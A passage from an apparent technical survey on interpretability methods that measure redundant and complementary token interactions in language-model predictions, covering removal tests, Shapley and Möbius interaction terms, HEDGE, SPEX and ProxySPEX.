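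Masking every passage that contained a key word or number, without having the model check each one, reduced survival further, to between 8% and 21%. But this masked three times the area, and only 27% of the additional passages were copies, compared with 61% when the model checked them. A number like 41% can occur many times in a report with different meanings, so part of the larger fall may come from masking unrelated text. A large joint effect is therefore convincing only if masking a control group of similar size has a much smaller effect.

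### A copy in the model's memory

A model sometimes gives the same answer after every known copy of a fact has been removed from the text. The search may have missed a copy. Yuan and colleagues found that the fact was still in the input in many of the cases where the answer stayed the same and there were no known copies. But the model may also have learned the fact in training, and no change to the text can remove that knowledge.

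Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused* by putting the same false value, such as a wrong date, in every retrieved passage that contained the original and asking the question again. If a model still gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. This happened for 1.2% of claims with the smallest of six models and 15.7% with Llama-3.1-8B. Models gave the original date more often when the false date was further from it.

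Leave-one-out did poorly at separating claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Redundancy is a likely reason, because a claim from memory and a claim supported by three passages can both stay the same when any one passage is removed. Asking the question without the document is an easy additional check, but it shows only whether the model can answer from memory, not whether it did so when the document was there.

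### Searching for minimal sets

Analysts who don't know which tokens to group can search for the groups. They first need to define a decision, such as calling a review positive if its score is at least 0.4. A minimal sufficient set is a set of tokens that supports the decision on its own but would not if any token were removed. The six-word text has three: {*great*}, {*superb*} and {*never*, *dull*}. Several sets with no tokens in common indicate redundancy, and a set with more than one token indicates complementarity.

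Together, the three sets give the model's rule for this decision: *great* OR *superb* OR (*never* AND *dull*). *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same form to describe which agents in a team support a result, and removes any set that contains a smaller sufficient one. Here, {*great*, *moving*} also reaches 0.4, but *moving* is unnecessary, so that set is removed and {*great*} stays.

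The opposite search looks for minimal sets of tokens whose removal changes the decision. In the example, these are {*great*, *superb*, *never*} and {*great*, *superb*, *dull*}. Each contains at least one word from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would preserve the decision. So if a text has three sufficient sets that don't overlap, removing one or two tokens can't change the decision, at least if adding tokens never lowers the score.

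Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, give a procedure for finding sufficient sets:

1. Remove tokens by greedy pruning, least damaging first, until none are left.
2. Add them back in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The tokens now present are one sufficient set.
3. Mask that set and repeat the search on the remaining tokens, until those tokens together no longer reach the threshold.

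In the six-word example, with ties broken by listing order, step 1 removes *great, film, moving, superb, never, dull*. Adding words back from the end gives {*never*, *dull*}. The next two searches find {*superb*} and {*great*}. That leaves *moving* and *film*, which score only 0.2, so the search ends. The first set has two words although one would have been enough, because the procedure guarantees only that no word in a set is superfluous, not that the set is the smallest possible.

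This search removes the least important token first, so it discards spare copies early and doesn't stall as the earlier one did. It continues to the end even if the output falls below the threshold, because a real model's output can recover after further removals. Finding *k* sets in a text of *n* tokens takes on the order of *kn*² model runs.

Carter and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly distinguishes two simple kinds of model. If the output is the largest of several scores, each computed from its own group of features and high enough by itself, the procedure returns each group as a separate set. If the output is the smallest of those scores, it returns all the groups as a single set. They also apply the procedure to a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. One enthusiastic review contained three separate sets of words, each enough by itself for a high aroma rating.

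The sets in this procedure can't overlap, which keeps their number small but may hide redundancy. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues give an example in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), using the text "Tastes good, refreshing" and an invented model that rates only taste. Both {*tastes*, *good*} and {*tastes*, *refreshing*} are sufficient, but once the procedure has found one and masked *tastes*, it can't find the other.

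Removing tokens can also create redundancy that the full text doesn't have. In another example by Camburu and colleagues, the text is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", and the model assigns each opinion to the nearest aspect of the beer. Without *smell* and the first *amazing*, the model assigns the second *amazing* to the taste. That makes the second *amazing* look like a substitute for the first, although the model doesn't use it that way in the full review.

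#### Sufficient sets that make no sense

A sufficient set may also mean nothing to a person. Feng and colleagues' input reduction procedure keeps removing words while the model's answer stays the same, trying several alternatives at each step to find the shortest result. It reduced questions about a paragraph to an average of 2.3 words. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the originals.

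Getting the same answer from "did" doesn't show that the word contained the same evidence as the whole question. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to the model never having learned to be less confident when information is missing. The paragraph also stayed in place, and it may have suggested the answer alone. This could be tested with an empty question. If the answer stayed the same, "did" would add nothing to it.

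Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), models remained confident with 95% of an image masked, although people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. Such sets of features describe how a model responds to a reduced input, but it is less certain that the model relies on the same features in the full input.

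Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. The average shortened question then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions, so part of the apparent redundancy had come from overconfidence.

### Retraining after removal

The tests so far keep the model fixed. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, instead remove tokens from a whole dataset and retrain the model. They build on ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced for images. ROAR masks the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest in each text, trains a new model on the masked texts and measures its performance. It then repeats this in steps of 10%, up to 90%. If the explanation is faithful, the new models should do worse than models trained with random tokens masked.

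Retraining avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it lets the new model learn to use redundant words. Given the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," a model may rely on *great*, and a faithful explanation will then rank that word first. But once *great* is masked throughout the data, the new model can learn to use *liked* and do just as well. If performance falls no more than it does under random masking, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the data may contain a substitute.

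Madsen and colleagues address this with Recursive ROAR. After each round of training, they recompute the explanation for the new model and use the new scores to choose which tokens to mask next. If the new model relies on *liked*, a faithful explanation ranks *liked* highly, so they mask it in the next round.

They first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. The features are

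**x** = **a***z*/10 + **d***η* + *ε*/10,

where the label is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, *η* and *ε* are noise, and only the first four entries of **a** are not zero. The best removal order takes those four features first. With the weights of a linear model as the explanation, Recursive ROAR gave exactly the same curve as this best order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

The four features, which Madsen and colleagues describe as mutually redundant, are also complementary. The noise *η* in each feature is typically about ten times as strong as the signal, so one feature alone gives little information about the label. A model needs a second feature to subtract the noise.

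They then compared explanations of two kinds of model on eight datasets. Their score is the area between the random curve and the explanation's curve, as a percentage of the area if performance had immediately fallen to its level with every token masked. Higher is better, and zero means no better than random. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | LSTM: attention, gradient, integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient, integrated gradients |
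|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (health records) | 66.5, 57.4, 11.4 | 57.9, 26.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8, 3.1, 32.5 | 25.4, 35.1 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 36.5, 18.7, −13.9 | 50.7, 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (questions that need three sentences) | 77.7, 73.0, 25.9 | 34.0, −27.9 |

No explanation was consistently best, and the same one could do well for one model and badly for the other. Redundancy affected measured faithfulness most on the diabetes data, whose records average more than 2,200 tokens and repeat a lot of information. There, the gradient-based explanation looked faithful only under Recursive ROAR.

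Masking 10% of the tokens at a time may still leave copies of the same evidence behind, or mask tokens that have already lost their importance. In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues masked one token per round. With RoBERTa and integrated gradients on the diabetes data, masking ten tokens this way lowered performance to 55%, while masking about 51 tokens in one step had lowered it only to 65%.

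Another problem is that masking can reveal the label. If masking removes *bad* from every negative review but leaves it in positive ones, *bad* becomes a sign of a positive review, and the model's performance may rise. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

Recomputing also helps only if the explanation gives at least one copy a high score. If the trained model uses both copies, leave-one-out can give both a score of zero in every round. Madsen and colleagues tested attention and three gradient-based methods, but not leave-one-out.

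Because every round trains a new model, the results apply to a type of model on a dataset and can't explain one prediction of a model already in use. They measure redundancy in the data, meaning that different words would let a model learn to predict the label equally well. Testing whether a fixed model treats words as interchangeable in one prediction requires deleting them from that model's input.

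Tokens can be redundant in the data without being redundant to the model, or the reverse. A model that has learned only *great* gives a lower score when *great* is missing, even if *liked* would have been just as useful for training. A badly trained model might respond equally to *great* and *film*, although only *great* is related to the rating.

### Credit for repeated evidence

Researchers disagree about how to score two passages even when they are clearly copies. Shapley values split the credit equally between them. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want an equal split because they aim to pay publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses.

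One method splits an answer into key points and has a language model score how well each source supports each point. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest score in the set. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.6 and 1.0, they share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.4. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.3 and 0.7, whereas leave-one-out gives 0 and 0.4.

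If credit is split equally among pages with the same fact, a publisher can gain credit by adding copies. Suppose two publishers each have one such page, so each gets half of the credit. If one of them posts eight more copies and the search engine retrieves them all, that publisher's share rises to nine tenths, though readers learn nothing new.

Splitting also happens in practice with ContextCite, which fits an additive formula to random removals. When Yuan and colleagues applied it to their documents, a listed passage with copies elsewhere scored about a third as much as a passage without copies. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage without copies. A passage may therefore score low only because the fact it contains appears three times.

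Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, take the opposite view and argue that repetition should earn no credit. Their method is called RISE, like the unrelated image method by Petsiuk and colleagues. It scores each part *C*ᵢ of a prompt by

*I*(*C*ᵢ; *T* | all other parts),

where *T* is the model's output. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, measures how much *C*ᵢ tells us about the output that the rest of the prompt doesn't already tell us. RISE then divides each result by the sum over all parts.

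Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who asks three people the way to a café. A says to walk two blocks and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The person asking turns left. The researchers say A should get most of the credit, B almost none because B only repeats A, and C none.

Their formula doesn't give this result, because A and B add nothing to each other and so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues themselves say this is true of exact duplicates in general. If C also scores zero, as they argue, the formula gives no one credit for the left turn. A would get the credit if the calculation compared each person's advice only with earlier advice, but B would get it if B had spoken first.

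They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, but this can't be true of exact copies. Suppose the output consists of two independent yes-or-no answers, one determined by passage P and the other by passage Q. Each passage contributes one of the output's two bits of information, so each scores 1/2. If someone adds a copy of P, both copies score 0 and Q scores 1. The copy meets their definition of redundant text because it adds no new information, yet it removes P's entire score. The claim holds for added text that is independent of both the output and the other passages.

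The experiments don't show conclusively that RISE is better. When Sengupta and colleagues repeated or reworded parts of prompts without changing the answer, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for attention and 0.81 for a removal-based method. They attribute the low correlation to RISE moving credit away from copies. In a separate test with GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out scored identically on both measures. This fits the formula, because both methods calculate what one part adds when everything else is present.

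For two exact copies that are together worth 1, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 and 0 | How much would the output fall without this copy? |
| RISE, before dividing by the sum | 0 and 0 | What does this copy tell us that the rest of the text doesn't? |
| Comparison with earlier text only | 1 and 0 | What does this copy add to the text before it? |
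| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | How should copies with equal roles share the credit? |
| Joint effect | 1 for the pair | How much does the output depend on this content? |

None of these rules shows which copy the model used, and Yuan and colleagues point out that masking can't show it either. Replacing facts, as Abbas and colleagues do, might give a clue. An analyst could put a different false value in each copy and see which one appears in the answer. But the passages would then contradict each other, and a model may choose between conflicting passages differently from how it uses two that agree.

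## Measuring interactions between tokens directly

A deletion curve reveals an interaction only if the removal order groups the tokens that interact. One can instead pick two tokens and calculate their interaction from four runs of the model. Because the result is for a specific pair, it shows which tokens depend on each other, and its sign shows the kind of dependence.

### Pair terms

The pair term of tokens *i* and *j* is

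*m*ᵢⱼ = *f*({*i*, *j*}) − *f*({*i*}) − *f*({*j*}) + *f*(∅).

The interaction between two tokens is the effect of adding both together minus the sum of the effects of adding each separately. It is zero if the tokens contribute independently. A negative value means the two contribute less together than separately, which indicates redundancy, and a positive value indicates complementarity.

For *great* and *superb* in the six-word example, the pair term is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = −0.4. For *never* and *dull* it is 0.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.4. The other 13 pairs have a pair term of zero.

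| Word | Shapley value | Addition effect | Pair term | Removal effect minus addition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 with *superb* | −0.4 |
| superb | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 with *great* | −0.4 |
| never | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 with *dull* | 0.4 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 with *never* | 0.4 |
| moving | 0.2 | 0.2 | none | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The pair terms tell apart the three roles that the Shapley value of 0.2 hides.

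The signs have this meaning only for words that raise the output. If *awful* and *terrible* each lower a score by 0.4, and also lower it by 0.4 together, their pair term is −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive even though the words are redundant. Interpreting the sign therefore requires the single effects too. The pair term also depends on the output scale, as with the two cues that were additive in log-odds but looked redundant in probability.

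### Larger sets

Möbius terms extend the same calculation to sets of any size. The term of a set *T* is

*m*_T = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*U*|) *f*(*U*),

where the sum runs over all subsets *U* of *T*, including the empty set and *T* itself. For one token this is the addition effect, and for two it is the pair term. For three tokens it is what the three contribute together beyond their single effects and their pair terms. Adding up the terms of all the sets within a text gives back the model's output for that text.

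The six-word text has 63 non-empty sets of words, but only five have a nonzero term: 0.4 each for *great* and *superb*, −0.4 for the two together, 0.4 for *never* and *dull* together, and 0.2 for *moving*. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the words in its set. *Great* gets 0.4 − 0.2, *never* gets 0 + 0.2 and *moving* gets 0.2, so all three score 0.2.

For sets of three or more tokens, the sign no longer has a simple meaning. Suppose the output is 1 if any of three synonyms is present. Each word then has a term of 1 and each pair has a term of −1, so these terms add up to 0. The term for all three words must be +1 to make the total 1, even though the words don't complement each other.

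Larger sets are sometimes needed, though. In the review "never dull, not boring", where either phrase is enough for a score of 1, each phrase has a pair term of 1 and the four words together have a term of −1. The pair terms show that each phrase needs both its words, and the four-word term shows that the phrases are redundant with each other. The three-part profile of unique, redundant and synergistic roles did not capture that redundancy.

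### Averaging the pair effect over contexts

A pair term measures how two words interact when all other words are absent, but they may interact differently in the full text. In "never dull, not boring", *never* and *not* have a pair term of 0. With *dull* and *boring* present, the same calculation gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because removing either word leaves one phrase intact, while removing both destroys both phrases. Measuring removal effects again after each removal, as in the test for redundant evidence, gives this full-text value.

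The Shapley interaction index averages the pair effect over all contexts, meaning all sets *S* of the other tokens:

*I*ᵢⱼ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)! × [*f*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S* with *j*) + *f*(*S*)].

The weights give every context size the same total influence. In "never dull, not boring", the index is 2/3 for two words of the same phrase and −1/3 for two words from different phrases, so it correctly identifies the first pair as complementary and the second as redundant. In the six-word example, the index equals the pair terms because a pair's interaction is the same in every context. Because the index is an average, it can be close to zero when a pair is redundant in some contexts and complementary in others.

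### A cheaper comparison

The last column of the table above separates the roles without computing any pair terms. A token's removal effect minus its addition effect equals the sum of the Möbius terms it shares with other tokens. Computing this difference for every token in a 300-token text takes 602 runs, compared with 45,151 for all the pair terms.

The terms in this sum can cancel, so a difference of 0 doesn't prove that a token acts alone. For example, a model might add 0.4 if *great* or *superb* is present, and another 0.4 if *truly* and *great* are both present. For the text *truly great superb*, the removal effect and the addition effect of *great* are both 0.4. Their difference is 0, even though *great* is redundant with *superb* (−0.4) and complementary with *truly* (+0.4). Each of the four words in *never dull, not boring* also has a difference of 0, from a pair term of 1 and a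 four-word term of −1.

### HEDGE: splitting a text at its weakest links

Words interact most with their neighbours, so a method can measure fewer pairs by focusing on neighbouring words. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) use this in HEDGE, which they present in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. HEDGE starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts one span into two until only single words remain. At each step, it tries every cut in every current span, calculates the Shapley interaction index between the two sides, and makes the cut with the lowest value. To save time, it averages the index over contexts made up of only two neighbouring spans.

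The resulting tree shows which words belong together. BERT correctly classified a film review containing the phrase "not a bad" as positive, and its tree kept the phrase together. An LSTM got the same review wrong, and its tree showed "bad" counting as negative by itself.

Chen and colleagues say HEDGE cuts where the interaction is weakest, but their formula picks the lowest signed value, and strongly redundant pairs have strongly negative values. In the six-word example, HEDGE would therefore cut between *great* and *superb* first and between *never* and *dull* last. The tree keeps complementary words together and separates redundant ones early, so someone looking for redundancy should read the interaction values as well as the tree.

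HEDGE scores each span by running the model on that span alone and taking the predicted label's output minus the highest output for any other label. A single word's score is therefore close to an addition effect. When Chen and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 20% of words from long film reviews, BERT's confidence fell by 0.411 with HEDGE's scores, 0.355 with sampled Shapley values and 0.335 with leave-one-out. When they deleted fewer words, leave-one-out did relatively well and sometimes better than HEDGE, similar to the crossing curves discussed earlier. This comparison tests the word scores and provides little evidence about the interactions.

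To test the phrases, they moved the words of the highest-scoring span to random places in the sentence. BERT's confidence fell by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones, while a convolutional network's fell by only 0.016 and 0.012. BERT evidently depends more on how the words are arranged. But the shuffled text still contains all the words, so the test measures the effect of word order, not whether the model needs the words jointly.

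HEDGE's main limitation is that it only considers adjacent spans. *PE* (2024) points out that HEDGE therefore misses interactions between words that are not next to each other. For instance, it couldn't show the link between the two occurrences of "Rodney" in the fact-checking example. A later greedy method removes this restriction but is slow, according to *PE*.

### Running every subset of a short text

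Short texts need no such restriction. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, ran two models, Laya and Jev, on every subset. Both are typed decision models, the kind Delaunay audited, which return a probability for each option supplied with a question. Laya has public weights, while Jev is available only through an online interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. The texts were 1,000 Portuguese and 1,000 English requests of the sort people make to a digital assistant, each with five possible intents.

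Each request was split into single words if it had at most eight, and otherwise into eight spans of nearly equal length, so no request needed more than 256 runs. The output was the log-odds of the chosen option. The median request took 64 runs, compared with 514 for a common method of approximating Shapley values. For Jev, running every combination of units cost about $0.0006 per request.

Two Portuguese requests illustrate the intended distinction. For "qual é a diferença horária entre a califórnia e nova york" (what is the time difference between California and New York), a version of Laya fine-tuned on Portuguese chose time conversion with a probability of 0.997. The word *horária* accounted for 0.995 of this. When words were removed in order of their removal effects, the area under the deletion curve was 0.05, where 1 would mean that the probability never fell. For "me notificar sobre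 os eventos no meu calendário" (notify me about the events in my calendar), the model chose a calendar entry with a probability of 0.9999. Removing any single word did not change the decision, and the area was 0.998.

Brom and Weigang conclude that the evidence in the second request is redundant. They may be right, but an area of 0.998 over eight words means that the model's confidence hardly fell at any step. If the curve includes the empty text, the model must be almost as confident without any words, so none of them are needed. This is plausible for the fine-tuned model. Given an empty request, it chose the same option as for the full request in 41.9% of cases, about twice the 20% expected by chance, and it usually picked the most frequent intent in its training data. The model's output for the empty text would show whether the words are redundant or simply unnecessary.

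#### How far single words and pairs go

Brom and Weigang next asked whether sets of more than two units matter. They took the outputs for all subsets of a request and fitted a formula with one coefficient per unit and one per pair. For Laya, the formula explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance, depending on the model version and language. They conclude that single words and pairs describe the decisions adequately for texts of up to eight units.

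This result doesn't hold for pair terms calculated from the empty text. Using only the Möbius terms for single units and pairs gave a negative median share, which is worse than predicting the average output. The three synonyms from above show how both results can hold. For the full text, the single and pair terms add up to 0, but the true output is 1. Over all eight subsets, this one error makes the share −14%. A fitted formula spreads the error over all the subsets and explains 86%. So a few pairs may be enough to describe a model's behaviour, but their coefficients have to be estimated from many contexts.

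#### Which order lowers the output fastest

Once the outputs for all subsets are known, every removal order can be scored without running the model again. Eight units have 40,320 possible orders. Brom and Weigang ranked each explanation's order by deletion area against all possible orders for the same request. A rank of 1 means no other order lowers the output faster.

The exact Shapley order did better than the occlusion order in all six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.23. Its average rank for Laya was 0.92 in Portuguese and 0.93 in English, so it was usually close to the best possible order. On Jev's rounded outputs, it averaged 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for occlusion. Rounding makes most removal effects exactly zero, so the tie-breaking rule determines most of the occlusion order.

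There was no detectable difference in performance between HEDGE and the Shapley values in any comparison. This is a little surprising, because HEDGE's published word score is close to an addition effect, and ordering by addition effects did worse than ordering by Shapley values in five of the six comparisons.

The model's confidence was little help in deciding which explanations to trust. For Laya, more confident decisions had only slightly more faithful Shapley orders. With the occlusion order, the correlation between confidence and deletion area varied in sign across model versions and languages, from −0.38 to +0.25.

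#### What rounding hides

When Jev returns 1.00 both for the full request and for the request without a word, both log-odds are above 5.3, but the difference between them is unknown. Brom and Weigang tested the effect of this rounding by applying it to Laya's outputs, whose exact values were known. Intervals that should have contained the true removal effect 90% of the time contained it only 55% to 59% of the time. In 60% to 70% of Jev's requests, the rounded outputs were enough to prove that at least one unit supported the decision, but they were enough to identify the most important unit in only 17% to 21%.

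Explanations also depended on the exact set-up. Two versions of Jev made the same decision on about 99% of requests, but for 10% to 13% of the units, they gave ranges of possible removal effects that didn't overlap. Replacing the three options other than the top two changed the winner or the runner-up about three-quarters of the time, in which case an explanation of why the original winner beat the runner-up no longer applies.

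### Planted tokens

Real requests don't come with a list of which words are redundant. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues proposed creating texts with known answers by planting artificial shortcuts in a classifier's training data, so that certain tokens gave away the label. If the trained model has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation should point to those tokens.

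Brom and Weigang adapted this protocol to the three roles by adding five invented tokens to Laya's Portuguese training data. One token determined an intent by itself (unique), either of two tokens determined a second intent (redundant), and two other tokens determined a third intent only when both were present (synergic). In three training runs, the model learned all three rules with an accuracy of about 97% or higher.

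They then checked whether the Möbius terms had the pattern that each rule implies. For the redundant pair, for example, the pair term had to be negative and at least half as large as the smaller of the two single terms. Every redundant test text met this condition. Only 35% to 38% of texts had the pattern for unique tokens, and 3% to 6% had the pattern for synergic tokens.

The unique token failed because it alone raised the probability to exactly 1 in the computer's number format, which puts a ceiling on the log-odds. A word that would add 2 to the log-odds in an empty text can add nothing next to the unique token, so the pair term is −2 and the two look redundant. The synergic tokens failed because each one moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4 on its own, much less than the joint term of about 17 but not zero. The rule implies zero because the training data gave these tokens no meaning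 alone.

A model can therefore follow a rule almost perfectly without combining the words as the rule suggests. Brom and Weigang kept only the redundant tokens as ground truth and compared how well several methods recognised them. The F1 scores below combine the share of a method's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, rounded outputs | 0.901 |
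| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Sign of removal effect minus addition effect | 0.773 |
| Möbius terms, exact outputs | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs, rounded outputs | 0.300 |

The Shapley interaction index did better on rounded outputs than the Möbius terms did on exact ones. The Möbius term for a pair depends on the model's output for a text with almost everything missing. The Shapley index averages over many contexts, so one odd output affects it less. The Bayesian model was meant to estimate how certain each interaction was. Brom and Weigang suspect that its estimates for pairs whose outputs had rounded to 1.00 were too uncertain to rule out an interaction of zero, but they didn't test this.

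The simple difference between removal and addition effects did reasonably well for a measure that needs so little computation. Cancellation may explain some of its errors. It is still unclear whether any of these methods can recognise unique or synergic words, because the planted tokens of those types didn't provide a reliable answer to compare with.

### Long texts: SPEX

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid testing every combination by assuming that the output depends on only a few sets of tokens (sparsity) and that these sets are small (low degree). They cite earlier work and their own experiments as evidence for both assumptions.

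The running example in the SPEX paper is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that assign one score per word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

The method uses a Fourier transform for sets, which writes the output as

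*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S* ∩ *T*|) *F*(*T*),

where the sum runs over all sets *T* of tokens. The coefficient *F*(*T*) counts positively if the text contains an even number of the tokens in *T*, and negatively if it contains an odd number. In the six-word example, only eight of the 64 coefficients are not zero: 0.5 for the empty set, −0.1 for each word except *film*, −0.1 for *great* and *superb*, and 0.1 for *never* and *dull*. When no larger sets are involved, as here, multiplying a pair's coefficient by 4 gives its pair term.

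SPEX finds the large coefficients in roughly four steps:

1. It chooses masks in a structured way, so that the outputs reveal sums of coefficients. Each sum collects the coefficients of many different sets.
2. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one that matters.
3. It repeats the measurements with the masks shifted by known patterns. Each shift either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens are in its set. The sequence of signs works like a code word that spells out the set, and an error-correcting code recovers the set even if the signs are noisy.
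4. It uses the sets it has found to clean up the remaining sums, and tries to decode those again.

The settings that Kang and colleagues used require about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log *n* model runs, or about 38,000 for 1,000 tokens if the logarithm is base 2. The factor of 5 comes from the error-correcting code and roughly limits the method to sets of up to five tokens.

Researchers tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering tasks. To measure faithfulness, they masked random parts of each input 10,000 times and compared the model's outputs with each explanation's predictions. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20% more faithful than methods that give each token one score. They also tested how much the output changed when they removed the tokens each method selected, using inputs of 32 to 63 units. On both question-answering tasks, removing SPEX's selections changed the output more than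 removing any other method's. On the film reviews, SPEX did about as well as methods limited to interactions between pairs.

As in the similar test of ContextCite, a typical masked text lacks about half of its tokens. An explanation may predict the model's output on such texts well and still be wrong about how removing one or two words from the full text changes the output. The removal test comes closer to measuring that change.

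### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by about a factor of ten by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of three tokens has a large coefficient, some of its pairs and single tokens usually do too.

They tested this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one token from its set and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. This was true more than 80% of the time.

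Complementary words can satisfy this assumption even if neither has an effect alone. "Never" and "dull" each have a coefficient of −0.1, because a single word's coefficient reflects its average effect over all contexts, including those where its partner is present. A perfectly balanced double negative would be an exception. If removing either "never" or "fails" turned a review from positive to negative, but removing both left it positive, the pair would have a large coefficient and each word's own coefficient would be zero.

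ProxySPEX masks random subsets of the tokens, runs the language model on each masked text, and trains a second model, which takes less compute to run, to predict the outputs. The second model consists of gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. A tree splits the data by whether one token is present and then splits each part by another token, so it easily finds pairs that interact if at least one of the two tokens also has an effect by itself. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the explanation's accuracy in the two tasks.

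Butler and colleagues used between 2*n* log₂ *n* and 8*n* log₂ *n* runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 tokens, whereas SPEX needs around 20,000. Across four tasks, with up to 512 words per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs 15% to 25% better than an additive formula fitted to the same runs. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the additive formula had stopped, which suggests that interactions accounted for the difference. SPEX often did worse than the additive formula with so few runs.

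Simulations confirmed that the trees do poorly when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues also warn that the reported interactions may misrepresent the language model when the trees imitate it badly. An analyst can check for this by comparing the trees' predictions with the model's outputs on new masks. The analyst can then remeasure the most important pairs in the full text with only a few more runs.

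### Pairs with a direction

All the measures so far give each pair of tokens one number. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, instead measure how much one token changes another token's score. They take any attribution method, calculate the score of token *i* while masking different sets of the other tokens, and use the Shapley value to divide the changes in that score among those tokens. The share given to token *j* is its influence on *i*. These influences, plus the score of *i* when all the other tokens are masked, add up to the ordinary score of *i*.

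Applied to Shapley values, this splits each of the identical scores in the six-word example into the token's score alone and the effect of other tokens. *Great* scores 0.4 alone and loses 0.2 because of *superb*. *Never* scores 0 alone and gains 0.2 because of *dull*. *Moving* scores 0.2 alone, and no other token affects it. With Shapley values, two tokens always affect each other's scores equally, but with methods based on gradients or attention the two effects can differ.

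Baniecki and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3, Google's language model, using a version of LRP designed for transformers. In a prompt about a recipe, the scores for single tokens highlighted "recipe", "vegan" and "butter", while the scores for pairs linked "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan". In a medical prompt, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Another strong pair was "class" and "ify", two pieces of one word, like *mov* and *ing* in the tokenizer example.

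These results come from a few prompts, and Baniecki and colleagues call them a qualitative showcase. They also had people label the interacting pairs in a sample of prompts and checked how many of those pairs the method found, which measures plausibility. The influences describe how one explanation's scores change, so they can't be more faithful to Gemma 3 than those scores are.

### Whether pairs score better in removal tests

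If interactions matter, explanations made of token pairs may do better in removal tests than lists of single tokens. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The two tasks were fact-checking and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Inputs for both tasks have two parts, and each pair linked one part to the other. The researchers tested two models with three scoring techniques on each task, for a total of 12 comparisons, and removed or kept the same number of distinct tokens for each type of explanation.

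Removing the tokens ranked highest by single-token explanations changed the prediction most often in seven comparisons. Token pairs came first in five and span pairs in none. When only the top tokens remained, span pairs preserved the prediction best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in the spans, which often contribute little to the prediction but make the remaining text more coherent.

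These tests can't show whether an explanation pairs the right tokens. Sun and colleagues turn the pairs into a list of tokens before removing any, so an explanation that links *great* with *dull* and *never* with *superb* gets the same score as one that links the same words correctly. Baniecki and colleagues suggest deletion and insertion curves for token pairs as a better test. Calculating the interaction of each reported pair in the full text would be more direct. This takes one model run for the full text, one for each word removed alone and one for each pair removed together.

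## What the shape of a curve can and cannot show

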